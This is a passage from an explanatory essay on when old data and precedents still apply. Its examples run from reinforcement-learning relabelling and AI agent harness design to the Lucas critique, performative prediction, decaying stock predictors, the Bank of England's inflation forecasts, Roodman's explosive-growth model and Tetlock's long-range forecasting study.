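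| Task | Neither | Relabelling only | New update only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Fall | 4.8% | 13.6% | 24.4% | 32.8% |
| Ant Push | 0.0% | 13.2% | 0.8% | 14.0% |
| Reacher | 95.4% | 92.8% | 96.1% | 32.4% |

Both changes seem to help on Ant Fall, while nearly all the gain on Ant Push comes from relabelling. On Reacher, each works well alone, but the combination is much worse. This may be because the two parts of the training pull the system in less similar directions when relabelling is on, as Liu and Jing measured. The Reacher results also show that a system can do very well without correcting its old records. As with the windows and weights discussed earlier, correcting for change can do more harm than good.

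### When nobody recorded the details

HIRO and HTB need a record of each situation and action, and a way to calculate how the current lower level would respond to any old situation. Institutions rarely have either. Suppose the grocery retailer's board minutes from 2019 record that home delivery failed. To reinterpret that failure as HIRO would, the board would need to know what the drivers and warehouse staff did at each point, and what today's staff would do in the same situations.

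HAC's relabelling needs less detail, because it uses only the result. If the minutes had recorded that the firm delivered 60% of orders on time, instead of just "home delivery failed", the board could at least compare that figure with what its warehouses can do now.

Developers who build agents from language models face a similar problem. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) notes that a harness, the software that turns a model into an agent, contains assumptions about what the model can't do alone, which go out of date as models improve. In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic described one example from a system for building applications. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish work too early as it approached what it took to be the limit on how much text it could handle, so the harness regularly started a fresh agent and gave it a written summary of the work so far. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly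 didn't have this problem, so the engineer removed the restarts.

Such summaries save space, but they usually leave out the step-by-step detail that relabelling needs, and an agent's written memories can leave it out too. Without that detail, developers have to test old limits again. The engineer first removed many parts of the harness at once, but performance fell and it was hard to tell which parts had mattered. Removing one part at a time worked better. With Claude Opus 4.6, the harness no longer had to divide the work into short stages, and the model worked coherently on an application for more than two hours. The separate planning agent was still useful, because without it the model built applications with fewer features.

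## What happens when decisions or opponents change the pattern?

People respond to the decisions of governments, banks and rivals, so acting on a pattern in past data may end the pattern. Even accurate, plentiful and recent data can then give the wrong answer, because all of it dates from before anyone acted on the pattern.

### The Lucas critique

In the 1960s and early 1970s, many economists thought that governments could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Their evidence was the Phillips curve, a pattern in which unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. Robert Lucas objected in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that such relationships come from decisions people make while expecting a certain policy. If the policy changes, people have reason to decide differently, and the relationship changes too.

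Suppose that unemployment, in percent, follows

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

plus random variation of about half a point. When prices rise faster than expected, firms mistake part of the rise for extra demand for their own goods, so they hire more workers. Under the old policy, inflation averages 2%, varies by about a point from year to year, and everyone expects 2%. An economist who compares unemployment with inflation will find

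unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation

The government then asks what would happen if it raised average inflation to 6%. The economist's equation gives 3% unemployment. But once people expect 6%, inflation no longer surprises them, and unemployment averages 5% again.

| Years of data from the old policy | Predicted unemployment | 95% range for the prediction | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3% | 2.2–3.8% | 5% |
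| 100 | 3% | 2.6–3.4% | 5% |
| 400 | 3% | 2.8–3.2% | 5% |

More data from the old policy only make the economist more certain of the wrong answer. A shorter look-back window doesn't help, because even last year's data come from that policy.

The new policy may seem to work at first. If the government raises inflation to 6% without warning, people still expect 2% in the first year, and unemployment falls to 3%. It climbs back to 5% as expectations catch up. If the government then returns to 2% inflation while people still expect 6%, unemployment rises to 7%. Lucas thought something similar had happened in his own time, when Phillips curves roughly forecast the first phase of the inflation but not the worsening trade-off that followed.

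The pattern reappears if the economist includes expected inflation in the equation, but the new equation may not keep holding either. In Lucas's model, sellers see the price of their own goods and can't tell how much of a rise is general inflation. Output responds to a surprise in the general price level in proportion to τ²/(τ² + σ²), where τ² is the variance of relative prices and σ² is the variance of those surprises. If the two variances are equal, the fraction is a half, but it falls to a fifth if a more erratic policy makes σ² four times as large, because sellers have learned to attribute most of a price rise to general inflation.

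Expectations can also greatly change an action's effects. Economists had estimated how tax credits affect business investment by assuming that firms saw every credit as permanent. Lucas calculated that a credit that comes and goes could, while available, raise investment about seven times as much as a permanent one, because firms hurry to invest before it ends. For a credit that is typically off for five years and on for one, the increase was about 4.5 times as large. He assumed that firms adjust fully within a year and granted that a more realistic delay would probably reduce the difference.

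Lucas thought that economic forecasters predicted the next few quarters well. They rarely used data from before 1947, although annual figures went back to 1929, and they often adjusted their equations to correct for recent errors. This worked because people usually change their habits slowly. But their success wasn't evidence that the same equations could predict the effects of a new policy.

Keynesian economists later questioned whether changes of this kind explained the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s. Lucas's argument shows that a relationship can change when policy does, but not how much it changes in a particular case. He acknowledged that relationships also drift for other reasons, such as new technology.

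### Predictions that change their own data

Machine-learning systems can similarly make their own data less reliable. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome being predicted. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge more interest, and the higher payments then make default more likely.

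The bank will probably see this as ordinary distribution shift and retrain its model on newer data. But the new model changes the data again. As *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out, the bank may soon need to retrain once more, and until then it will be using a model that no longer fits the data.

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two goals. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower average error, accounting for each model's effects on the data.

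The following example adapts one of theirs. A bank divides its borrowers into a risky group and a safe group. If it forecast 50% for both, 70% of the risky group and 30% of the safe group would pay late. For every 10 points that a forecast moves away from 50%, the resulting interest rate moves the actual figure another 2 points in the same direction. If the bank forecasts 70% for the risky group, 74% pay late. It retrains and forecasts 74%, and the actual figure becomes 74.8%. For the risky group, the two solutions are:

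- **Stable:** forecast 50% + 20%/(1 − 0.2) = 75%, actual figure 75%, mean squared error 0.1875
- **Optimal:** forecast 50% + 20%/(1 − 0.4) = 83.3%, actual figure 76.7%, mean squared error 0.1833

The optimal model exaggerates the difference between the two groups because its forecasts then push their outcomes further apart, and more lopsided outcomes are easier to predict. So the bank gets a lower error partly by making risky borrowers pay late more often, which is bad for them and probably for the bank too. Even a model that accounts for its own effects can lead to poor decisions if it is optimized only for accuracy.

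Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles on a stable model if the data respond only mildly to changes in the model and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. Otherwise, retraining can fail to converge. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that an algorithm that updates as data arrive converges to stability however the data respond to the model, as long as its average regret shrinks to zero over time.

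Finding the optimal model is harder, because the bank needs to know how borrowers would respond to models it has never used. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024) notes that data exist only for models already deployed, so the learner has to extrapolate. Lucas's government had the same problem, since it had no data from a period when people expected 6% inflation.

Data from existing users can also be a poor guide to everyone else. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study the case where an app's predictions affect both its current users and the wider population. In the worst case, current users behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite, so the model looks most accurate on the users its developers can check. Rodemann and colleagues also find a trade-off between changing the world through predictions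 and learning from it.

This affects which past data are relevant. Perdomo and colleagues assume that a given model produces the same distribution of data whenever it is deployed. Under that assumption, if the bank is about to bring back a model from ten years ago, data from that time would be a better guide than last month's. Real borrowers may have changed since then, but it is still worth recording which model or policy was in force for each observation.

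### Investors who read the research

Borrowers and workers respond to a policy in their own interest, and they may not care whether anyone's forecast comes true. Opponents have a reason to make a forecast fail, as when drone crews in Ukraine change their methods to get past a new defence. Investors fall somewhere in between. They aren't trying to spoil anyone's forecast, but when they buy a share before a predictable rise, they push its price up early and leave less of the rise to come.

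McLean and Pontiff (*Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, 2016) measured this effect for 97 predictors of stock returns from 80 academic studies. For most predictors, they simulated buying the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and betting against the fifth with the lowest. They then compared returns during the years the original study covered, between the end of its data and its publication, and after publication.

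Returns were 26% lower between the end of a study's sample and its publication, and 58% lower after publication. The first drop mostly reflects luck in some of the original findings, though a few investors may have seen the research early. McLean and Pontiff attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who learned from the published studies. Consistent with this, returns fell less where trading on a predictor was riskier or more expensive, and trading in the relevant shares increased after publication.

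The predictors' average return was 0.58% a month in the periods covered by the original studies, 0.40% between those periods and publication, and 0.26% after publication. These periods averaged 323, 56 and 156 months. An investor who weighted all those months equally would expect about 0.47% a month, nearly 80% more than the average return since publication.

But publication may not be the main cause. In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) used a computer to search 29,000 accounting ratios for ones that had predicted returns in the same periods as the published studies. These ratios kept 51% of their original returns afterwards, compared with 53% for the published predictors. If publication were the main cause, the unpublished ratios should have held up better. However, many of them reflected the same themes as published research,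 such as investment and share issues, so investors who traded on the research may have weakened them as well.

Chen and colleagues looked at the kinds of ratio that had worked best from 1963 to 1980. On average, the returns from these ratios didn't weaken between 1981 and 2004, but then fell to about 40% of their original level. An investor relying on them in 2004 would have been badly disappointed, despite 24 years of success after the original data ended. Other researchers have linked the fall to the internet as well as to academic publishing.

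### When old opponents matter again

An opponent who adapts may also return to an old strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who keeps losing with rock may switch to paper, then to scissors when the learner catches up, and then back to rock. A learner who keeps only recent games will have forgotten how to beat rock by then.

AI systems that learn by playing against themselves can get caught in such cycles. If strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a system that always trains against its latest version can cycle through them indefinitely without improving. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals et al., 2019) describes this problem in its account of AlphaStar, a system Google DeepMind built to play a strategy video game. In the paper's tests, this kind of training produced agents with a high overall rating that were more likely to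 lose to their own earlier versions.

AlphaStar's developers therefore kept old versions as opponents. The main agents played about a third of their training games against themselves and most of the rest against past players, including some they had once beaten but could no longer beat. The finished system ranked above 99.8% of active human players.

The developers could do this because the old versions were still available to play against and each game took few resources. A general can't replay an old war, but the result is still a reason to keep records of strategies that opponents have abandoned, since they may have abandoned them only because the defence was working.

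### Looking for relationships that survive a change of policy

Lucas's remedy was to model the decisions behind the pattern. In a structural economic model, economists specify what households and firms want and what they can do, then work out how those households and firms would behave under a different policy. This works only if the theory of how people form expectations is sound and the policy doesn't change underlying preferences or technology. People must also understand the policy, so Lucas thought economists could hope to predict responses to an announced rule, but not to a series of improvised decisions.

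Statisticians have tried to find durable relationships without a full theory. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2016) introduced one such method in *Causal inference by using invariant prediction*. It uses data from several environments, such as countries or periods with different policies:

1. For each possible set of predictors, test whether its relationship with the outcome is the same in every environment.
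2. Reject the sets whose relationship changes.
3. Keep only the predictors that appear in every remaining set.

In the unemployment example, suppose there are data from both the 2% policy and the 6% policy. When inflation is 4%, unemployment averages 4% under the first policy and 6% under the second, so the method rejects inflation as a predictor on its own. Inflation and expected inflation together pass the test, but so does the empty set, because unemployment averages 5% under both policies. No predictor appears in every set that passes, so the method wouldn't identify any causes. It would still have helped the government by showing that average unemployment was the same under both policies.

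The method needs environments that differ enough to expose unstable relationships, and it fails if an environment directly changes how the outcome responds to its causes. A government that has only tried one policy has nothing to compare. Data from an old regime are valuable here because conditions were different, so a learner who discards everything before the last break can no longer find out which relationships survived it.

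In practice, methods based on this idea have often done no better than ordinary training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) used seven collections of images to compare many methods for coping with new conditions. No other method beat carefully tuned ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average.

*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) reports a test closer to public policy, with 16 prediction tasks from areas such as health, employment and education. Models that used all the available information were more accurate than models restricted to likely causes, in both familiar and new settings. Information that isn't causal can be useful as long as its link to the outcome holds. Restricting a model to causes has a similar drawback to relying on a general military maxim, which lasts longer than a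 specific rule but predicts less.

These tests may understate the weaknesses of ordinary training. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen et al., 2025) argues that many standard tests don't include the kind of change that makes an unreliable pattern harmful, so a model can rely on such patterns without being penalised. There is therefore fairly good evidence that looking for invariant relationships brings little benefit when a model moves between similar hospitals or states, but much less evidence about whether it helps when a government or an opponent changes the pattern itself.

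Structural theories don't have a clear record of success either. Chen and colleagues found that, after the original studies, stock predictors backed by a formal economic model did worse than other predictors, though only a few had such backing.

### The inflation forecasts of 2021–2022

In August 2021, the Bank of England forecast that UK inflation would peak at 4% that winter and return to about 2% by the end of 2023. Inflation reached 10.8% in the last quarter of 2022, 8.2 percentage points above the forecast for that quarter. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) examines what went wrong.

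The Bank's main forecasting model, COMPASS, is a structural model of the kind that grew out of Lucas's work. The Bank's quarterly data start in 1987, so they omit the high inflation of the 1970s. Staff add their own judgement to the model's results and take future energy prices and interest rates largely from financial markets.

About 4 points of the error came from energy prices, which rose far more than markets had expected, especially after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Higher prices for other traded goods added almost another point. The Bank estimates that these prices may have added 2 more points because they affected UK inflation faster and more strongly than in the past. So at the peak, most of the error came from events the Bank hadn't foreseen, and a smaller part came from relationships that had changed.

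Since mid-2021, inflation has averaged nearly 2 percentage points above the Bank's two-year-ahead forecasts, and wage growth has averaged nearly 3 points above them. Energy prices fell faster than expected after their peak, so they can't explain these later errors. The Bank thinks high inflation led people to expect more of it and ask for higher wages, which raised prices further. Workers may also have become less willing to accept a fall in real pay. The Bank concluded that estimates from past episodes were "unlikely to be a good guide to behaviour this time".

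This resembles the Lucas critique, since a relationship from a period of low inflation failed when people had reason to behave differently. But the Bank hadn't changed its inflation target, and events mostly outside its control set off the change. Some of the relationships may also have been wrong before the crisis. *Forecast accuracy and efficiency at the Bank of England* (Kanngiesser and Willems, 2024) found that the Bank's forecasts since 2011 tended to underestimate how much wage growth raises inflation, and were based on too weak a link between unemployment and inflation.

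In 2023, the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. His report, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024), found that other forecasters had done about as badly. The table gives the typical error of inflation forecasts one year ahead, in percentage points.

| Forecaster | 2015–2019 | Mid-2021 to autumn 2023 |
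|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 0.64 | 4.60 |
| European Central Bank | 0.67 | 4.99 |
| Sweden's central bank | 0.38 | 5.01 |
| Bank of Canada | 0.41 | 3.07 |
| Norway's central bank | 1.02 | 3.63 |
| New Zealand's central bank | 0.65 | 4.22 |
| Average of outside forecasters of UK inflation | 0.62 | 4.67 |

A good record before the pandemic didn't guarantee a good one afterwards. Sweden's central bank went from having the smallest errors to the largest, although the Bank of Canada went from the second-smallest to the smallest.

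Bernanke thought unusually large errors were probably unavoidable, but he still found weaknesses in the Bank's forecasting. The Bank started each forecast from the previous one and made small changes, and staff used their judgement to cover up problems with the models. Both habits could make the Bank slower to recognise that the economy had changed. He also recommended that new models not assume people will always expect inflation to return to target in the long run.

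The Bank has since compared its forecasts with several alternatives. For inflation one year ahead, from 2015 to 2025, a simple model that extrapolated from past inflation had errors about 20% larger than the Bank's. COMPASS on its own did about as well as the Bank one year ahead and slightly better two and three years ahead. For wage growth one year ahead, COMPASS's errors were almost twice the Bank's, while simple extrapolation did as well as the Bank. The comparison favours COMPASS because the version tested dates from 2025, after staff had improved its treatment of energy in light of the crisis.

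*Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) likewise finds that the Bank's inflation forecasts were accurate relative to common benchmarks. But the benchmarks may also have been slow to adapt. In *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?* (2026), Castle, Doornik and Hendry argue that the Bank should have reacted sooner. When several forecasts in a row are too low, and by growing amounts, the errors can be used to estimate the new trend. They find that updating a model this way would have given substantially better forecasts than the Bank's.

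The test covered a period when inflation was already known to have surged. A forecaster who reacts quickly will sometimes mistake a temporary change for a lasting one, as the Bank of England did in August 2022 when it assumed that gas prices would stay close to their record high. Prices soon fell, and the long recession the Bank had forecast didn't happen.

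## Can the choice of starting date decide a long-run forecast?

A forecast of the world economy in 2100 depends heavily on where the data begin. Since 1900, output per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year, with no sign of speeding up. But total world output has grown faster and faster since 10,000 BCE. A forecaster who starts in 1900 will expect the rest of this century to resemble the last one, while one who starts in 10,000 BCE may expect much faster growth than any on record.

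Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, assembled estimates of world output going back to the Stone Age. He did this work at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker. His figures imply these average growth rates, after inflation:

| Period | Average growth per year |
|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE–1 CE | 0.04% |
| 1–1000 | 0.04% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.17% |
| 1500–1820 | 0.31% |
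| 1820–1913 | 1.4% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% |
| 1950–1973 | 4.9% |
| 1973–2019 | 3.4% |

Over the whole table, growth rises more than eightyfold. Someone who saw only the last two rows would conclude that growth slows as the economy gets larger.

The two patterns partly describe different things, because total output also rises when population grows and when poorer countries catch up. But output per person in several rich countries shows a similar long acceleration, so the two patterns still conflict.

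### A growth rate that rises with output

Economists can express both patterns with one equation. If y is output and s is a constant, then

increase in y per year = s × y^(1+B)

Dividing by y gives the growth rate, g = s × y^B. The growth rate stays at s if B is 0 and rises with output if B is above 0. With B = 0.55, it doubles each time output grows by a factor of about 3.5.

An economy like this reaches infinite output on a definite date. Since g is proportional to y^B, it rises at a rate of B × g, which means that 1/g falls by B every year. When 1/g reaches zero, growth is infinite, so

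years to blow-up = 1 / (B × g)

If growth is now 3% and B is 0.55, then 1/g starts at 33.3, falls by 0.55 a year, and reaches zero after about 61 years. Most of the acceleration comes late. Growth takes 30 years to reach 6%, another 15 to reach 12%, and fewer than eight more to reach 24%.

The date is very sensitive to the current growth rate. At 2%, blow-up is 91 years away, but at 7% it is only 26.

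The usual explanation for a B above 0 is that many people can use an idea at once. Doubling the number of workers and machines doubles output, and doubling technology as well quadruples it. The economy then has four times as much to reinvest, so the next round of growth is faster.

### Why the published median is 2047

Roodman first circulated his analysis on 15 June 2020 and posted it on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026, but the data still end in 2019. His full model adds a constant rate of depreciation and continual random shocks, so an epidemic or an early invention can change everything that follows. Using data starting in 10,000 BCE, he estimated B at 0.55 and the median date of infinite output at 2047, 28 years after the data end. The simple formula gives 61 years.

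The difference comes mostly from the growth rate at the start of the forecast. In the model, current growth depends on the size of the economy, not on its recent growth. With Roodman's estimates, an economy the size of the world's in 2019 should grow by about 7.1% a year, twice the actual rate of roughly 3.5%. Putting 7.1% into the formula gives about 25 years, or 2044, and the random shocks account for most of the remaining three years. Starting from the actual rate would give about 2071.

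The forecast date has also moved later. When Roodman used only data up to 2000, the median date was 2031. Adding the next 19 years of data pushed it to 2047, because growth didn't speed up as the model predicted.

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, describes how, in 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to 2,000 years of population estimates. Apparently as a joke, they predicted that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, eight years after they published, and had halved by 2020.

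Roodman doesn't expect infinite output in 2047. It is physically impossible, so something the equation leaves out must become important first, such as the time new ideas take to spread, changes in people's behaviour, or the natural resources that growth can use up. When he included resource depletion in a related model, output rose sharply and then collapsed. His 95% range of 16 years either side of 2047 assumes that the equation is right. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest. It might grow explosively, most plausibly because of AI, or it might collapse.

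### What happens when the record starts earlier

Roodman also ran the model on data from 1 million BCE. For each starting date, he ran it both with every year after 1950 and with only about one year in ten. The last column below gives the chance, judged from the start of the record, that output would never take off.

| Record starts | Data after 1950 | B | Median date of infinite output | Chance of no take-off |
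|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | Every year | 0.52 | 2060 | 98% |
| 1 million BCE | Every ten years | 0.63 | 2041 | 61% |
| 10,000 BCE | Every year | 0.43 | 2073 | 15% |
| 10,000 BCE | Every ten years | 0.55 | 2047 | Almost 0% |

Once a forecaster has chosen the accelerating equation, how they treat the recent data affects the forecast more than how far back the record goes. Adding 990,000 years of history moves the median date by 6 to 13 years, while thinning out the data for the last 70 years moves it by 19 to 26.

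The starting date has a much larger effect on the estimated probability that civilisation would arise. Using data from 1 million BCE onward, its rise was either very unlikely or somewhat unlikely, while using data from 10,000 BCE onward, it was likely or almost certain. Most of these estimates have very wide margins of error, so the data support few firm conclusions about how likely it was.

Roodman mildly prefers the last row. He leaves out the earliest data because humans developed language only 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, and ideas probably spread very differently before then. He uses data from only one year in ten because short-term booms and slumps in annual data may make B look too small. Both reasons are sensible, but another careful researcher could have chosen differently and published a forecast of 2073.

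The choice of what to measure matters even more. Applied to population instead of output, with the same starting date and almost the same B, the model gives a median blow-up date of 2175. This is later than for output because population growth has slowed much more than economic growth.

### One accelerating curve or several growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson describes the same history as a series of growth modes, first hunting, then farming, then industry, each with its own roughly constant growth rate. In his model, all three were present from the start, but the faster ones began so small that they took a long time to become noticeable.

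Suppose one sector of an economy grows by 0.05% a year, while another starts a thousand times smaller but grows by 5% a year. After 50 years, the whole economy is growing by only about 0.1% a year. After 200 years, the initially small sector makes up most of the economy, and overall growth is close to 5%. Total output seems to follow a law of acceleration, even though each sector has grown at a constant rate.

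If history works like this, the next mode could be much faster than the current one, but its speed is very hard to estimate because Hanson's three modes give only two transitions to extrapolate from. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) thought the economy might enter a new mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. By 2000, according to Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, he had shortened his estimate of the doubling time to roughly two weeks or less. Doubling every four years means growth of 19% a year, while doubling every two weeks means a 67-million-fold increase in a year.

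Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who commented on drafts of Roodman's paper, has two main objections to the accelerating curve. He thinks the ancient data are too unreliable to show a steady acceleration, and that the industrial revolution may have been a single break between two quite different kinds of economy.

The ancient data are weak. Historians have a few censuses and estimates of how many people each kind of farming could feed. Roodman's output figure for 10,000 BCE is a guess of four million people multiplied by an assumed subsistence income of $400 each. He uses margins of error of 5% for 1900, 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE.

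According to Roodman's figures, output rose about fivefold between the year 1 and 1700. At that rate, it would have risen roughly 14,000-fold between 10,000 BCE and the year 1. It rose only 49-fold, so growth seems to have sped up long before the industrial revolution.

But suppose output was 75% higher than estimated in the year 1 and 25% lower in 1700, which the margins of error allow. The same calculation then gives a 96-fold rise before the year 1, compared with 86-fold in the corrected record, so a single constant growth rate would fit almost perfectly. Both errors would have to be large and in the right direction, and the estimate for 5000 BCE would still be far too low. But growth after that date could have risen because farming spread, which Hanson already counts as a separate mode.

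Garfinkel's own test, using population data up to 1700, gave a range for B of about −0.2 to 0.5. This range is compatible with a slowdown, constant growth, or strong acceleration.

Roodman checked whether errors in the ancient data affect his forecast. Moving all the output figures up or down by an amount based on their margins of error changed the median date only to 2043 or 2050. This is a good answer to the worry that the date depends on exact ancient figures, but not to Garfinkel's objection that we can't tell from the data whether the accelerating equation is right.

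Another of Roodman's tests supports the idea of a break. He fitted the model to data up to 1700 and simulated what came next. Actual output in 1820 was around the 95th percentile of the simulations. He repeated the test for 1870 and 1913, each time using all the data up to the previous observation, and actual output was above the 90th percentile both times. Every observation since 1990 has ranked unusually low. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, and that his model can't fully account for either the industrial revolution or the steadier growth of recent decades.

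Yakovenko (2025), in *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*, also found a change at about that time when he re-examined population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023. Population at first grew at a constant rate, then gradually accelerated. It began to follow a curve that reaches infinity in 2030 only around 1700, though von Foerster had fitted this kind of curve to the whole record. Yakovenko expects population to peak soon instead. In a talk abstract, he attributes the change around 1700 to the industrial revolution and the mass use of fossil fuels.

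His results also show that the data only loosely determine early growth. The rate is equivalent to about 0.048% a year in the published paper but 0.033% in the talk abstract. Both versions describe the same pattern and give the same date, 2030, so the later data largely determine that date.

However, Holden Karnofsky argues on his blog, Cold Takes, that if growth came in separate modes, the economy has switched to a much faster mode before and could do so again. He thinks separate modes would weaken the case for explosive growth this century but leave his main conclusions about right. Part of the dispute was also about whether B is 1, a value close to what earlier research on population had found. Roodman replied that the exact value matters little, because any B above 0 eventually leads to a blow-up.

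### Does a richer world still produce more researchers?

We can't tell from the historical curve whether growth will accelerate again, because the cause of past acceleration may no longer operate. Davidson (2021) treats this possibility as central in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for Open Philanthropy.

For most of history, new ideas raised output, higher output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Around 1880, people in the leading economies began to have fewer children as they became richer, so higher output no longer led to a larger population. This would explain both the long acceleration and the steady growth since 1900.

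Davidson thinks the most likely explanation for steady growth is that new ideas are getting harder to find, while the number of researchers has grown fast enough to compensate. Suppose that after each 1% improvement in technology, it takes 2% more researchers to keep up the same pace. If the number of researchers rises by 4% a year, technology can keep improving by 2% a year. If it rises by only 1% a year, progress eventually slows to 0.5%. This explanation implies that economic growth per person will slow as world population growth slows, so even the last century's 2% growth may not be a safe forecast.

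AI could restore the loop if it can do most of human researchers' work. Higher output would then pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas and raise output again. Better technology would make it possible to build AI researchers ever faster, so growth could accelerate even if ideas kept getting harder to find. Davidson defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year and concludes that it is plausible by 2100 but far from certain. One of the strongest objections is that a few tasks AI can't do might hold back everything else.

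Roodman's date is therefore of limited use for forecasting the effects of AI. His equation is built on the assumption that the loop has been running all along, so we can't use it to predict when AI might restart the loop. If AI does restart it, the new growth could also differ greatly from the old, because a company can copy an AI system far faster than a family can raise a child.

Expert opinion is of limited help here. In the survey that Davidson discusses, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. But the organisers had shown them growth rates only for 1900–2000, and hadn't mentioned the longer-run acceleration in growth or AI. The experts might have given the same answers after seeing the full record, but the survey didn't test this.

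AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds it unclear whether to rely on the long acceleration or the recent stagnation. Davidson suggests giving recent data more weight in near-term forecasts, because it is more reliable, and the long record more weight in long-term ones. This is reasonable for someone who doesn't know why growth changed, since a longer forecast leaves more time for another change. But the length of the forecast is a poor guide for someone who has evidence about the causes. The last century would be misleading even for a ten-year forecast if AI restored the loop next year, and the acceleration before 1880 would be misleading even for 2100 if nothing restored it.

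A record that starts in 1900 leaves out the earlier acceleration in growth, so the starting date can decide a forecast by excluding the possibility that growth could accelerate again. But a longer record includes farming and hunting economies that worked differently from ours, and estimates that could be wrong by 75% or more. Roodman, Hanson and Davidson all used a longer record and came to different conclusions, mainly because they assumed different causes of growth. More accurate estimates of output in Roman times would do little to settle their disagreement. Evidence on whether AI spending now speeds up discovery, as population growth once did, would help much more.

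## How well do human and AI forecasters tell which precedents still apply?

Some long-range forecasts are now old enough to check. In 1988 and 1997, as a side project to his larger study of expert judgement, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked people to predict political events up to 25 years away. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, compares these predictions with what had happened by 2022.

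### Forecasting 25 years ahead

Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power, and prove it with a test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. Some of them specialised in the topic, and the rest were highly educated generalists. They spent only about a minute on each country.

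The researchers gave each forecast a Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| Topic and horizon | Share that changed | Always predicting no change | Predicting the average rate | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
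| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The "average rate" column gives every country the same probability, equal to the share that actually changed. This is a demanding standard because nobody could have known that share in advance. Both groups still beat it at 10 and 25 years, so they had some idea which countries differed from the rest.

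Specialists were better than generalists at this for nuclear weapons. They gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went nuclear within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't, while generalists gave 52% and 13%. When specialists put the chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. Specialists had no advantage on borders. They gave an average of 37% to the borders that changed within 25 years, generalists gave 41%, and both gave 14% to those that didn't change. As the forecast horizon lengthened, errors grew about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

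One explanation is that the specialists had a better reference class. A participant wrote in 1997 that many states could build a bomb but had strong reasons not to, that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers, and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that four questions might be enough to reproduce such forecasts: whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it sees a threat to its existence, whether alliances could reassure it, and whether outside pressure could stop it. These questions group countries by what causes them to build a bomb, so they can still be useful when different countries come under suspicion.

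The physics of building a nuclear bomb is also much better understood than the politics of breaking up a country. Poast's commentary, *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, adds that someone who only follows the news will probably miss technical obstacles and overestimate how easily a country can get the bomb. Border disputes require less technical knowledge, so generalists can follow them nearly as well as specialists. Both explanations are plausible, but they were proposed after the results were known, and two topics are too few to test them.

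The nuclear result also rests on only three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. The main statistical comparison treats 126 combinations of country, year and horizon as separate cases, although a single test by Pakistan affects several of them. This makes the specialists' advantage look more certain than it is. The advantage still remained when the researchers looked only at the three countries that went nuclear, and when they added others that had caused concern, such as Iran and Libya.

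Scores also depend on which of the possible outcomes happened. In 1997, nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, while generalists put it at 13%. None was used, so the specialists scored better. If one had been used, the generalists would have scored better, with 0.73 against the specialists' 0.85. We can't tell from the outcome whether the specialists were right to give a lower chance or the world was lucky.

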